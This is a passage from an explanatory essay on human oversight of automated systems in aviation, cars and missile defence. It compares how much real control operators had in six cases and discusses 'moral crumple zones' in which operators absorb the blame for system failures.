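|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Over four minutes | That the wings had stalled | Reliable speeds, for about a minute | At first |
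| 737 MAX | Seconds at a time | Why the nose kept dropping | The true angle of the wings | At first |
| F-16 pull-up | A second or two | That the ground was so close | Anything missing from its map | Usually, after a needless pull-up |
| Level 3 car | Ten seconds | What happened while they looked away | An understanding of unusual scenes | Usually, if it only stops |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | Whose aircraft it was | The same | No |
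| USS Vincennes | A few minutes | That the aircraft was climbing | Little, by Kahn and colleagues' account | No |

The phrase "a human in the loop" accurately described the Vincennes, whose crew made the decision themselves and got it wrong. It fit the Patriot crew less well, because they did little more than consent to the machine's conclusion. The 737 MAX pilots had partial control, because there was a way to stop MCAS but Boeing had made it hard to know when and how to use it. The Air France 447 pilots had complete control but could not use it, and more time would not have helped unless they had also understood the stall. A Level 3 driver has real control only after taking over.

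The most successful of the six arrangements is the F-16's, which needs no human involvement in the final second before impact. It works because the machine can take only one action, and that action is rarely harmful. The same approach works wherever one direction is safe, as with the port's crane, so an army could let a machine cancel an attack but not start one.

Missile defence has no safe default, because both firing and holding fire can kill people. An army could limit automatic fire to targets faster than any crewed aircraft, and require a second source of identification before firing at anything slower. Some slower missiles and drones might then get through, so commanders would have to weigh that risk against the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft.

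### Who takes the blame

A person who has control in name only may still take the blame for the result. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching television, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had designed the job and removed the second person from the car.

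People can be blamed even when they have done nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves than that the software was wrong. With autonomous vehicles, however, Kahn and colleagues note that the public often blames the software and overlooks how the driver used it.

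Ramos told his commander that he had made the decision to fire and was responsible for it. He could honestly say so because he had weighed the reports and could have held fire. The new targeting doctrine also holds commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use, but it does not give them the time or information to overrule those tools. A manufacturer or army that relies on a person to intervene should first show that ordinary operators can do so with all the alarms sounding. If it has not, it should share the blame when they fail to intervene.
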